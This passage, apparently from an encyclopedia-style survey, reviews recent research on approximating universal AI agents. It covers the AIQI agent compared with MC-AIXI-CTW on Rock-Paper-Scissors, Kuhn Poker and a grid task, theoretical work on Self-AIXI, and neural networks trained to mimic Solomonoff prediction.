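In 2026, Kim and Lee built a version of their model-free agent AIQI that uses CTW and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid. AIQI predicts the bits of a rounded return, so it needs no tree search. In Rock-Paper-Scissors they used a horizon of four steps and nine levels of return, which matches the number of possible totals of four rewards of −1, 0 or 1. Over eight runs per game, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time. The comparison favours AIQI in the 4×4 Grid, where Kim and Lee cut MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations to 40 per decision. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with far more computation.

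Other recent work is theoretical or approximates only the predictor. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) treats a language model as a Turing machine that assigns probabilities to the next token. Genewein and colleagues say existing algorithms for approximating universal agents are still impractical, and warn that brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computing power to become steadily more intelligent.

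*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trains neural networks to predict as Solomonoff's method does, using the output of randomly generated programs as training data. The results suggest that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies. The networks only learn to continue a sequence, with no actions or rewards. To train an agent this way, someone would also have to decide which bits of a program's output encode the agent's reward and how to read them as a number.
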